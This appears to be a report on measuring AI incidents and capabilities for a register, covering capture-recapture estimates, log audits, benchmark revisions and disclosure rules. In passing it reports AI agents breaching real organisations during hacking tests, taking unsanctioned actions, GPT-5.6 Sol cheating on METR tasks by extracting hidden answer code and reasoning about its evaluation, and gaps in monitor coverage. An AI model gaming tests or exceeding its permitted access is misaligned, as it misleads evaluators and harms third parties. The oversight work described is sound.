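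Health researchers use this method to check disease registries, and others have adapted it to deaths at sea. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses data on which reporting systems recorded each incident and how many people died. It then estimates how many incidents no system recorded and how many people died in them. The people running an AI register could similarly estimate the number of affected organisations as well as the number of incidents. The Mediterranean model assumes that the set of reporting systems is the same for every group of incidents, but the AI reporting channels were still being set up in 2026.

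The AI lists would also have to be independent, meaning that an incident's place on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. Often it does, as when OpenAI acknowledged the RubyGems intrusion only after third parties had reported it. Such prompting makes a register look more complete than it is. If 8 of the 20 shared incidents reached the developers' list this way, developers found only 32 incidents by themselves, 12 of which outsiders also found. The estimated total then rises to 80 (32 × 30 ÷ 12), with 30 incidents on neither list instead of 10.

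Public databases also copy from one another. Agarwal and Nene found that the AIAAIC Repository had submitted 25 incidents to the AI Incident Database. Anyone who treated these as independent discoveries would underestimate how many incidents both databases had missed.

Well-known firms and serious harms create the same bias without any copying. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, media-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. Every list is likely to include a dramatic incident at a famous developer and miss a minor one at an obscure firm. The overlap then reflects the famous cases, so the estimate is too low. Separate estimates for large and small firms would help if each group has enough cases.

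Dependence between the lists can also make the estimate too high. This happens when fewer incidents appear on both lists because a developer pays victims to keep quiet, or because victims who contact the developer see no need to tell anyone else.

Missed matches, such as treating Hugging Face's notice and OpenAI's later statement as separate incidents, have a similar effect. If the register missed 5 of the 20 matches, it would estimate 80 incidents instead of 60. Duplicate entries make matching harder. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD's monitor groups news articles within a four-day window, so later coverage can split one incident into several entries.

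Some entries are also not real incidents. If 5 of the outsiders' 30 incidents turned out to be the work of human hackers, and none of the 5 was on the developers' list, the estimate would fall from 60 to 50. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) addresses the same problem in disease registries, where some diagnoses are wrong. A receiving body should therefore check a sample of entries on each list before comparing the lists.

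A bigger limitation is that outsiders can't see some incidents. Suppose 10 of the 40 on the developers' list stayed inside test environments. Each list then has 30 incidents that outsiders could have seen, and 20 of these are on both lists, so the estimate for such incidents is 45. The only data on internal incidents is the 10 that developers reported. The original estimate of 60 assumes that developers also reported two thirds of the internal incidents, which would mean there were 15. If they reported one in ten, there were 100 internal incidents and 145 altogether. Nobody can tell from the two lists which figure is right, and developers have less reason to report an incident that nobody else can discover.

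Outside evidence can reduce this problem by making more incidents visible, and records that the developer doesn't control are especially useful for a second list. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe how the research organisation Transluce examined the records of urlquery.net, a public website. Transluce traced suspected AI agent activity back to March 2026, and possibly to November 2025, whereas OpenAI's own account began in May. However, Transluce could firmly link only some of the activity to OpenAI.

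An estimate based on developers' and outsiders' lists will miss incidents that neither group could have detected. Some harms don't produce an event that anyone could report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, gives the example of a child who slowly becomes dependent on an AI system. Finding such harms requires surveys or studies of users.

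### Undetected incidents and random log audits

When the evidence is in a developer's logs, an auditor can estimate how many incidents the developer has missed by reading a random sample. The auditor should:

1. obtain a complete list of runs from system records, so that the developer can't leave any out
2. choose runs at random, without telling the developer which ones in advance
3. apply the register's definition to every chosen run, including those that no monitor flagged
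4. have a second reader check some of the results

If an auditor reads 10,000 runs out of a million and finds 4 incidents, the estimate for the million is 400, with a 95% interval of about 110 to 1,020. If the auditor finds none, the million runs could still contain up to about 300 incidents, because after *n* runs without an incident, the true rate is probably below 3 in *n*.

Random sampling works well for frequent, minor misbehaviour, such as agents submitting forms without permission, but poorly for rare breaches. In September, Anthropic's first scan set aside about 472 million of 481 million transcripts because they showed no sign of internet access. If an auditor read 30,000 of those at random and found no breach, up to 47,000 of them could still contain one. To rule out more than ten, the auditor would have to read well over 100 million.

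An auditor can get more from the same effort by sampling risky runs more heavily and adjusting for this in the estimate. For example, they could read one in ten of the runs with internet access and one in 10,000 of the rest. Each incident found in the first group would then count as 10, and each in the second as 10,000. The auditor still needs to sample the second group because it may include runs wrongly classified as having no internet access, whose incidents the audit would otherwise miss.

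Monitors that cover only part of the activity leave similar gaps. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two of its published cases. If OpenAI chose the 20% at random, the monitors would miss a one-off event 80% of the time, but a behaviour that occurred in ten separate samples only about 11% of the time. Partial monitoring can therefore be good enough to find repeated faults while missing most isolated ones.

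Auditors also need to know what share of breaches the search finds. They could plant 50 invented transcripts containing breaches and count how many it finds. If it finds 40, they can estimate that it misses about one real breach in five, provided the invented breaches are as hard to spot as real ones.

Anthropic's September search found all four known breaches again, which serves as a small test of this kind. A search that catches only half of such breaches would pass this test about 6% of the time, so the result does not prove that the search is highly reliable. But if there were five more breaches, even a search that catches only half would have just a 3% chance of missing them all. Both figures assume that the search catches or misses each breach independently.

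Counts can also be too low after someone has detected an incident. When Hugging Face investigated its own breach, its first automated scan found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that a later reconstruction found, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. They also quote OpenAI's statement that reviewing "petabytes of agent activity logs" will take months. Any totals OpenAI reports before it finishes that review are therefore provisional.

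### The breach rate in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's July post contains enough information to calculate a rate. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs in which the company's models could have reached the internet, and in four of those six runs the model attacked the same organisation. Counting each run as an incident would double the total to six.

| Unit | Number | Rate per 100,000 runs | 95% interval |
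|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a breach | 6 | 4.3 | 1.6 to 9.3 |
| Incidents | 3 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 6.2 |

The intervals show how much the rates could vary by chance if breaches were independent and the search had found them all. The four runs against the same organisation were clearly not independent, because they used the same test, whose fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. The interval for incidents is therefore more realistic, although all three incidents also occurred in tests from one partner and had a common cause.

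Anthropic later acknowledged that the search had missed some transcripts. The January breach, which was in those transcripts, raised the number of runs with a breach from six to seven. But the other missed transcripts also belong in the total number of runs, so dividing seven by 141,006 would be wrong.

An average over all the runs can also hide where breaches are concentrated. If the partner's tests accounted for 10,000 of the runs, the breach rate would be 60 per 100,000 in those runs and zero in the rest. The runs with breaches lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and longer runs give an agent more opportunities to do damage, so a rate per hour might be more informative.

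Finally, the rate comes from cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic asked its models to break into systems, with the safeguards in customers' versions switched off. It is almost no use for estimating how often Claude would break into a company's systems during ordinary work, such as helping someone with a spreadsheet.

### Counts and rates

An incident rate is the number of incidents for a given amount of use. If incidents rise from 20 to 30 while agent runs rise from 10 million to 30 million, the count rises by half but the rate halves, from 2 to 1 per million runs. The count matters to the organisations harmed and to those who have to respond, but the rate is better for judging whether the agents have become safer.

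The choice of denominator can change a rate enormously. Seven runs with breaches among Anthropic's 481 million transcripts come to about 1.5 per 100 million, roughly 2,900 times lower than the July rate. The larger collection includes training environments and many tests unrelated to hacking. A developer wanting to look safe could add millions of harmless transcripts to its total, so a register should define the denominator rather than leave it to developers.

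In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, about 1,900 times the share of Anthropic's runs that contained a breach. But the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and counted more kinds of behaviour, such as creating fake identities, so the difference doesn't show how much safer Anthropic's own tests were.

Comparisons within the institute's test are fairer because the conditions were similar. Lemieux and Abouzeid report 17 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in 43 runs (about 40 per 100 runs) and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 35 runs (about 6 per 100). One run can contain several actions, so these rates are less certain than if the actions were spread evenly across runs.

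Most public registers have no denominator for calculating incident rates. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its counts cannot be used to estimate how often incidents occur or how risky a vendor is. Its largest block of records comes from one research site, and firms seldom report the occasions when a safeguard worked. The registry also gives a malware campaign one record, however many victims there were.

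Self-driving cars are an exception. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12). That figure needs checking because the paper gives the period as 85 months and its dates span 74, but the difference in monthly counts is clear.

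The connection is too weak for anyone to recover California's collision count by multiplying the database's figure by a fixed number. The database tends to record crashes that attract news coverage, while the state also receives reports of minor ones.

The database's raw count of incidents was roughly flat between December 2020 and November 2024, but incidents per million miles appeared to decline. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the number of incidents reflected growing use rather than worsening safety. But the decline was not statistically significant, so their data can't establish that the cars became safer.

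Nobody counts how often people use deepfake tools, so Abraham and colleagues substituted the number of stars that users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, had given to eight popular tools, with each star losing half its weight after two years. Stars measure interest more directly than use, because one person may star a tool and never run it, while another makes thousands of videos. AI developers have much better information about use, including their agents' runs, hours and tool calls, and could report it alongside their incidents.

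### Under-reporting in medicine and workplaces

Other fields have measured how much their reporting systems miss. *Under-reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study had found harmful reactions through intensive monitoring and checked how many had reached the ordinary reporting systems. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. In the studies of serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

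A median under-reporting rate of 94% means that the true number of reactions was about 17 times the number reported. But the middle half of the estimates ranges from about 6 to 50 times, so even two studies of drug reactions could give very different answers.

Legal duties don't guarantee complete records either. US employers have to record many work-related injuries and illnesses, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys a sample of employers every year. *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (Rosenman et al., 2006) matched the survey's Michigan records with four other sources, including workers' compensation claims. The survey had missed 61% of the cases in the combined records for 1999 to 2001. The figure rose to as much as 68% when the researchers used capture-recapture to allow for cases missing from every source.

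The table shows what these ratios would imply if they held for AI, using the 20 known cases counted earlier. It also includes the estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US regulator.

| Borrowed from | Share reported | Implied number of AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife collisions with aircraft | 91% | 22 |
| Workplace injuries and illnesses in Michigan | 39% | 51 |
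| Drug reactions, median | 6% | 333 |

The answers range from 22 to 333, and nothing known about AI incidents shows which is closest. AI developers are also in a very different position from doctors and pilots. A doctor who doesn't report a rash may be busy or unsure whether the drug caused it, but the patient knows about the rash. An AI developer may not know that its agent visited a live website. The developer may also face a lawsuit if it reports a breach, while a pilot who reports a bird strike usually doesn't.

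A few companies also account for most of the AI cases, so one firm's decision to search its logs can change the ratio within weeks, as happened in July 2026. Researchers in medicine and workplace safety could also check reports against other data, such as intensive monitoring or compensation claims. Until AI has an equivalent, these studies are useful mainly as a warning that voluntary and even compulsory reporting systems can miss most of what happens.

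### When to publish a range

An estimate is reasonable when its assumptions are plausible and small changes in the data don't alter it much. For a reporting triangle, that requires several quarters with the same definitions and similar reporting habits. For capture-recapture, it requires sources that find incidents independently and share many of them. If lists of 40 and 30 incidents share only three, the estimated total is 400. If one of those matches turns out to be a mistake, the estimate rises to 600. A register with so few matches should not publish either number as its best estimate.

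Bounds are more transparent in such cases because they separate evidence from assumptions. The lower bound is the number of confirmed incidents after removing duplicates and false reports. An upper bound usually needs an audit or an explicit assumption.

The developer that found 16 incidents in 80% of its logs had at least 16 in total. Incidents could be up to three times as frequent in the remaining logs, perhaps because the developer reviewed its best-organised logs first. The total could then be as high as 28, instead of the 20 calculated earlier. The register can publish "16 to 28" with the threefold assumption and the reason for it, so that readers who think three times is too high or too low can recalculate the range.

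Sometimes no defensible upper bound exists. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched public posts on the social network X for signs of AI models acting deceptively. It concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, but that nobody can determine how much higher without developers' internal monitoring data.

The same is true of the internal incidents in the two-list example. The register could report at least 50 known incidents, including 10 that no outsider could have seen, and estimate that outsiders could have seen about 45 in total. It should leave the total number of internal incidents blank until an auditor has sampled the developers' logs.

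## Collect capability data that will be revised

Unlike an incident, which has a date even if nobody knows it yet, a capability has no date, because a model may have been able to do something for months before anyone tested it. The measured figure for a capability also depends on the model version, the tools, the effort spent and the scoring rule.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how much a score can depend on the test set-up. ARC Prize, a non-profit, tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of puzzle games that come without instructions, using two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). The standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The other also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort with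 the standard harness, and a best score of 99.9% with the other. None of these figures is wrong, but each means little unless the harness and reasoning effort are reported with it.

### Four kinds of revision

**A changed calculation.** METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. It is not how long the model can work alone, and one of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), complains that many people overstate its precision. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

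Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. It had penalised steep curves, which made every curve too shallow and lengthened the strongest models' horizons (METR, 2026). Few tasks in the suite are long enough to show where these models start to fail, so their horizons depend heavily on the curve's shape. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, although the models' answers had not changed.

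The correction was smaller than some of the uncertainties METR described in the same post. Leaving out publicly available tasks cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the gap mostly reflects how much a few tasks can move the result.

Outsiders have since recalculated the horizons too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On 20 November, METR published a new capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and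 more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so readers should not simply append its figures to the older series.

**Corrected test items.** FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. On 11 May 2026, Epoch warned on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised new scores after people had checked. On 12 June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The changelog lists no later correction.

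Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board but rankings stayed similar. Errors of this kind lower the scores of strong models most. If the answer key is wrong for 30% of problems, a perfect solver scores 70%, while a model that can solve only a tenth of the problems loses about 3 points. Uncorrected errors can therefore make progress appear to slow as models approach the ceiling.

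**Rescoring.** ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model takes on a level with a human baseline and squares the ratio. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons: one lucky player could set the old baseline, and under the old cap, one poor level lowered the score for an otherwise excellent game.

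Suppose five people finish a level in 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 actions, and a model takes 60. Under the old rule, the model scores (12 ÷ 60)², or 4%. Under the new rule, it scores (15 ÷ 60)², or 6.25%, for the same play.

ARC Prize called the overall effect marginal, at about half a percentage point, but the best model at launch had scored only 0.37%. The March version of the ARC-AGI-3 paper ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with that score. The revised *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50% and gives Gemini 0.40%. The revision was also incomplete, since one passage still names the second-best player as the official baseline.

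By September, Astra's scores had made the difference between 0.37% and 0.50% look trivial, but the argument over test conditions continued. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with two of its own settings. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both of its harnesses.

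**An unsettled scoring rule.** In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The horizon depends on how the scorer treats such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
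| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of the three numbers robust. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. METR's data file had no logged update after 8 May when Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* read it on 6 October, so METR had apparently not added Sol to the main series by then. METR was right to publish all three numbers, because a single one would have hidden a disagreement about what the test should measure.

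### What a capability record should contain

A receiving body needs enough detail to tell an improved model from a changed test. The right-hand column shows why each field matters.

| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | Exact version, and which safeguards were on | METR had access to both Sol's final version and a "railfree" one |
| Dates | When testing began and ended, and when the model was released | A late test can make a capability look new |
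| Test version | Tasks, answer key and scoring rule | FrontierMath's two versions give different scores for the same model |
| Tools and harness | Software, memory and any internet access | Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score went from 7.8% to 38.3% |
| Effort | Reasoning setting, token and time limits, attempts and cost | Astra's score went from 17.5% to 62.7% |
| Cheating | Number of attempts and how the scorer treated them | Sol's horizon went from 11.3 to over 270 hours |
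| Measurer | Who ran the test, who paid and who could edit the results | OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it |
| Result | Score, interval and number of tasks | One of Tier 4's 41 private problems is worth 2.4 points |
| Vintage | Date of the calculation, and a link to the earlier value | METR's March correction needed no new test |

The record should also have a status label. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* labels as "preview" any unofficial results that may rest on incomplete testing. Epoch AI lists attempts that broke the test's protocol on *FrontierMath Erdős*, a set of problems connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős, but does not count those attempts towards a model's score. Both practices keep useful information without mixing it with official results.

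Even a single model's estimate can differ between data vintages. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 289 minutes on METR's original tasks, 320 minutes on the larger set of January 2026, and about 294 minutes in the October data file, after the correction. METR keeps the old and new series side by side and logs its changes on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In August, however, an answer on that page still gave GPT-5's horizon as about 137 minutes, which matches the old series, while the new series gives 214 minutes.

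Capability records will have gaps as well. METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models, because it lacks the capacity to test them all and publishes only estimates it is confident in. The strongest models are the hardest to measure, so the gaps are unlikely to be random, and a chart of published figures may miss the models that matter most. Developers should file a record even when a test fails, marking the result "no reliable estimate" and giving the reason.

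### How to link an old series to a new one

When a test changes, someone has to measure several models on both the old and new versions. METR did this in January 2026, when it expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and published new horizons for 14 of the 33 models in the old series (METR, 2026). Seven of the 14 appear below.

| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
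| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The figures for the weak models fell and those for the strong ones rose, so a link between old and new figures needs different factors at different levels. The simplest link, which multiplies every old figure by the average ratio of new to old, would miss both changes because they nearly cancel out, giving a geometric mean of 0.96 for these seven models.

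For the five models with horizons above 50 minutes, the average factor is 1.23. Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes on the old tasks, and multiplying by this factor gives about 134 minutes on the new ones. Because the five factors run from 1.07 to 1.55, it is more accurate to report a range of 117 to 169 minutes, labelled "linked, not measured". That range leaves out the uncertainty in each original measurement, which is larger.

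The new tasks also changed the measured trend. Since 2023, the horizon had doubled every 165 days in the old series but every 131 days in the new one. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had to use the old figures for models from before 2023, so we can't tell from the longer trend whether the new tasks would have changed the early results.

METR replaced its testing software at the same time, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. o3's time horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, three models got nearly the same results with either software. METR could therefore conclude that the software explained only a small part of the change.

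ARC Prize introduced new scoring rules and new versions of games on the same day, 14 April (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). *Workspace Optimization* (2026), which counts 15 republished games, points out that comparing results from before and after that date mixes up the agent's quality, the test's content and the scoring. ARC Prize does publish an identifier for each game version, along with action counts, which let *OPINE-World* (2026) check which results used the same games and leave two systems out of its main comparison.

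A receiving body could avoid most of these problems with three rules:

1. Test weak, average and strong models both ways, and do it before their developers retire them. METR could not re-estimate some old models because they were no longer available.
2. Change one thing at a time, or run enough extra tests to separate the effects.
3. Keep the original answers and logs. A new scoring rule can then be applied to old runs, whereas new questions require new runs.

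### Why developers may shade capability figures

A high capability score attracts customers and investors, but it can also oblige a developer to add safeguards or delay a release. The developer may therefore want a high score in its marketing and a low one in its safety report.

A developer can often report a low figure to a regulator and advertise a high one without saying anything false. If a safety policy required stronger safeguards once a model's time horizon passed 24 hours, a developer with Sol's results could report 11.3 hours to the regulator and advertise 71 hours. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and METR published the range. But a receiving body should require firms to use the same capability record in their reports and their advertising.

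A developer can overstate a model's capability simply by reporting its best run. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs will be about 2.3 points above the average. A developer can also train a model for the test, sometimes without meaning to. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 of METR's tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered in 2025, and that their topics were public.

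A developer can understate a capability by testing with little reasoning effort, few tools or a short time limit. The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, and METR observed Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. Tests for safety decisions should therefore use the strongest set-up that a determined user or the developer's own staff could realistically build. A developer should also notify the receiving body when the upper end of the interval crosses the threshold, even if the best estimate doesn't. Under METR's usual rule, Sol's interval reached 40 hours, which would have triggered a notice in the invented example.

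Outside measurement helps, but how much depends on the terms of the evaluation. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on Sol. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

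### Checking Anthropic's index of AI-led research

Some capability data come from inside the developer, and no public test can reproduce them. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models made the ratings behind the estimate.

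If the same rater judged both months in the same way, the low February figure is somewhat reassuring, because a rater that mislabelled many human-led projects as Claude-led would have reported a higher share. But a newer rater might label work as Claude-led more readily. If it wrongly labelled 10% of human-led work as Claude-led and correctly labelled 90% of Claude-led work, a reported share of 26% would mean a true share of 20%.

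An outside check would need to:

- draw a random sample from a complete list of the work, including abandoned projects
- have human experts rate the sample without seeing Claude's ratings
- use one rater model and one set of instructions on work from both months
- test whether the answer changes when the index counts hours, tasks or importance
- publish the rate of disagreement, even if the projects stay confidential

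METR ran a related check on how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to unreleased models' results, data on training and computing power, and staff interviews. Using Anthropic's index of test results, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 documentation. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

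The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier Anthropic document put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Part of the rise from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 within a few weeks came from a change in which models counted, rather than from acceleration. All three numbers also fall within METR's interval.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it found most useful. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. A receiving body with its own confidential access could at least check whether the removed evidence supports the published conclusion.

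### Reporting capabilities to government

Kolt and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers report safety-critical information, including dangerous capabilities, to government, other developers and independent experts. The level of detail would depend on the recipient. A ministry might need to know that a model can help with a cyberattack, while another developer needs to know how to test for that capability. The proposal suits provisional data because experts could question a result before officials act on it, but the proposal still needs a common record like the one above.

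Governments and firms have tried several narrower arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the recipient gets | Timing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US compute reporting | Notice of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, with security measures and safety-test results | Quarterly, under a rule proposed in 2024 | Abandoned in 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Law |
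| EU Code of Practice | A report on the model's risks, including evaluation results | Before release, with later updates | Voluntary |
| Public testing institutes | Access to the model itself | Often before release | Voluntary |
| Frontier Model Forum | Information on "capabilities of concern" | Continuing | Members only |

The American compute rule would have used the Defense Production Act to demand information from developers, but it never took effect because President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. Computing power is easier to record than capability, and its definition need not change whenever a test does. But it is a poor guide to what a model can do. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, without any additional training.

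California's summaries cover models that the public may never see, which is valuable because developers often use new models internally first. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and does not have to give the state the underlying scores. Two firms could both comply while using tests whose results cannot be compared.

Public institutes avoid part of this problem by running their own tests. In 2024 the US institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to new models before and after release. It tested some of them jointly with its British counterpart. An institute can test different firms' models under the same conditions, but it may have only a few weeks to do so, and the developer may change the model afterwards. The institute should therefore retest the released version on at least a few of the same tasks and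 publish any difference as a revision.

The Frontier Model Forum's category of "capabilities of concern" includes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, cyberattacks and autonomous action by models. Members may use what they learn only for listed safety purposes, such as designing evaluations. The definition sets no score at which a capability becomes a concern, so one member may share an early warning that another would not.

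Individual promises are even less consistent. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than Anthropic's ASL-2 standard. Google DeepMind aimed to share information if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so the wording may have changed. Google DeepMind's condition is narrow, because a developer that trusted its own safeguards might consider the risk mitigated and not report it.

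### What is too dangerous to circulate widely

A report that a model can help build a weapon should not itself help anyone build one. The receiving body can usually publish the type of capability, the test version, the conditions and whether the model crossed a threshold. Other details need tighter limits:

- **Other developers** may need to know which safeguard failed and how to test for the weakness, but not the exact prompts that produce harmful instructions.
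- **Cleared specialists** may need the test questions, the transcripts and the techniques that brought out the capability.
- **Working attack code and complete weapons protocols** should normally stay in a secure system at the developer or testing institute, where inspectors can examine them without taking copies.

Even an exact score can be sensitive if it could help an attacker choose between models. In that case, the receiving body could publish a band, such as "above the threshold", and share the exact score only with officials.

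Test questions also need protection, because a test no longer gives a useful result once a model has been trained on the answers. ARC Prize makes 25 of its 135 environments public, uses 55 to test models through their developers' systems, and shares the other 55 with only a very limited number of partners. Epoch warns that published solutions to its Erdős problems may end up in later models' training data. If a receiving body circulated every developer's test questions to all the others, it could spoil the tests within one generation of models.

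It can be hard to tell whether a developer is withholding information for commercial or security reasons. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's report removed confidential data that could speed up other AI developers. Withholding such data protects the company's lead, but it may also slow the spread of risky capabilities. Developers who mark a field "withheld" should therefore state commercial and security reasons separately, and a specialist at the receiving body should check any claim of danger.

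## Publish the results and decide what should be compulsory

A receiving body can use reports to publish urgent warnings, lessons for other developers, and regular counts. These need different timetables because a warning may be useless after a few days, whereas a count becomes more accurate with time.

An urgent warning should go out within hours to anyone who can act on it. If agents are exploiting a flaw in a software package, the warning should name the package, the affected versions and any temporary fix. It doesn't need to name the developer whose agent found the flaw.

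The receiving body can usually wait to publish a lesson until the developer has fixed the cause. In one of Anthropic's tests, for example, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. The receiving body could advise developers to check invented company names before a hacking test, without naming Anthropic, the model or the test. It could also combine similar cases and give the quarter instead of the date. However, readers may then be unable to tell whether a lesson applies to their own models. Leaving out the developer's name gives no protection if the developer has already published the case.

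Regular counts need an estimate of their completeness and a note on definitions. Using the figures from the earlier reporting triangle, a release could read:

> Developers have so far reported 30 incidents for July to September, compared with 25 in the first count for the previous quarter. Past reporting delays suggest the total will reach about 54 after six months, so this count is about 56% complete. The estimate leaves out incidents that nobody will report. The definition of an incident is the same as last quarter.

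After a change of definition, the release should give the count under both the old and the new one.

### Why anonymity is hard with so few firms

Suppose three developers report to a register that publishes only their combined total of 40 incidents. The first developer knows that it reported 22 and has read a rival's blog post disclosing 12, so it can work out that the third reported 6.

Statistical offices test for this problem before they publish a table. A common rule requires at least three contributors, and this total has three. The p-percent rule limits how closely the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest one's figure. Here the firm with 12 incidents can calculate that the largest firm has at most 28, which is 27% above the true figure of 22. An office that required a margin of 15% would publish the total.

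Both tests miss the problem because they don't account for contributors that have published their own figures. The register should subtract public figures before applying the tests. Here, that leaves 28 incidents between two firms, and each can work out the other's exact count by subtracting its own.

Statistical offices have several remedies, and nearly all of them make the published figure less useful.

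| Remedy | What the first firm can infer about the third | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the total | Nothing from this figure | The total, and often a second figure |
| Add five smaller firms with 9 incidents between them, and publish 49 | 0 to 15 incidents | A separate figure for the leading developers |
| Round to the nearest 10 | 1 to 10 | Some changes, since 35 and 44 both become 40 |
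| Publish a band of 30 to 49 | 0 to 15 | Any change within the band |
| Add a random number from −5 to 5, here +2, and publish 42 | 3 to 13 | The exact count, and confidence in small changes |
| Ask the firms for permission to publish | The exact figure, with the third firm's consent | Nothing, unless a firm refuses |

Withholding one figure often requires withholding another. If the register omits one quarter's figure but includes the other three and the annual total, anyone can find the missing figure by subtraction.

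Random noise works better for large populations than for small counts. The US Census Bureau added it to results from the 2020 census, but an error of 5 that hardly matters for a city of 100,000 people is an eighth of a count of 40. Noise is also harder to use when counts are revised. If the register draws a new random number for each revision, readers can average the results and get close to the true count. If it keeps the same number, a change from 42 to 45 reveals exactly three extra incidents, and readers will guess whose they are if only one developer has just searched its logs.

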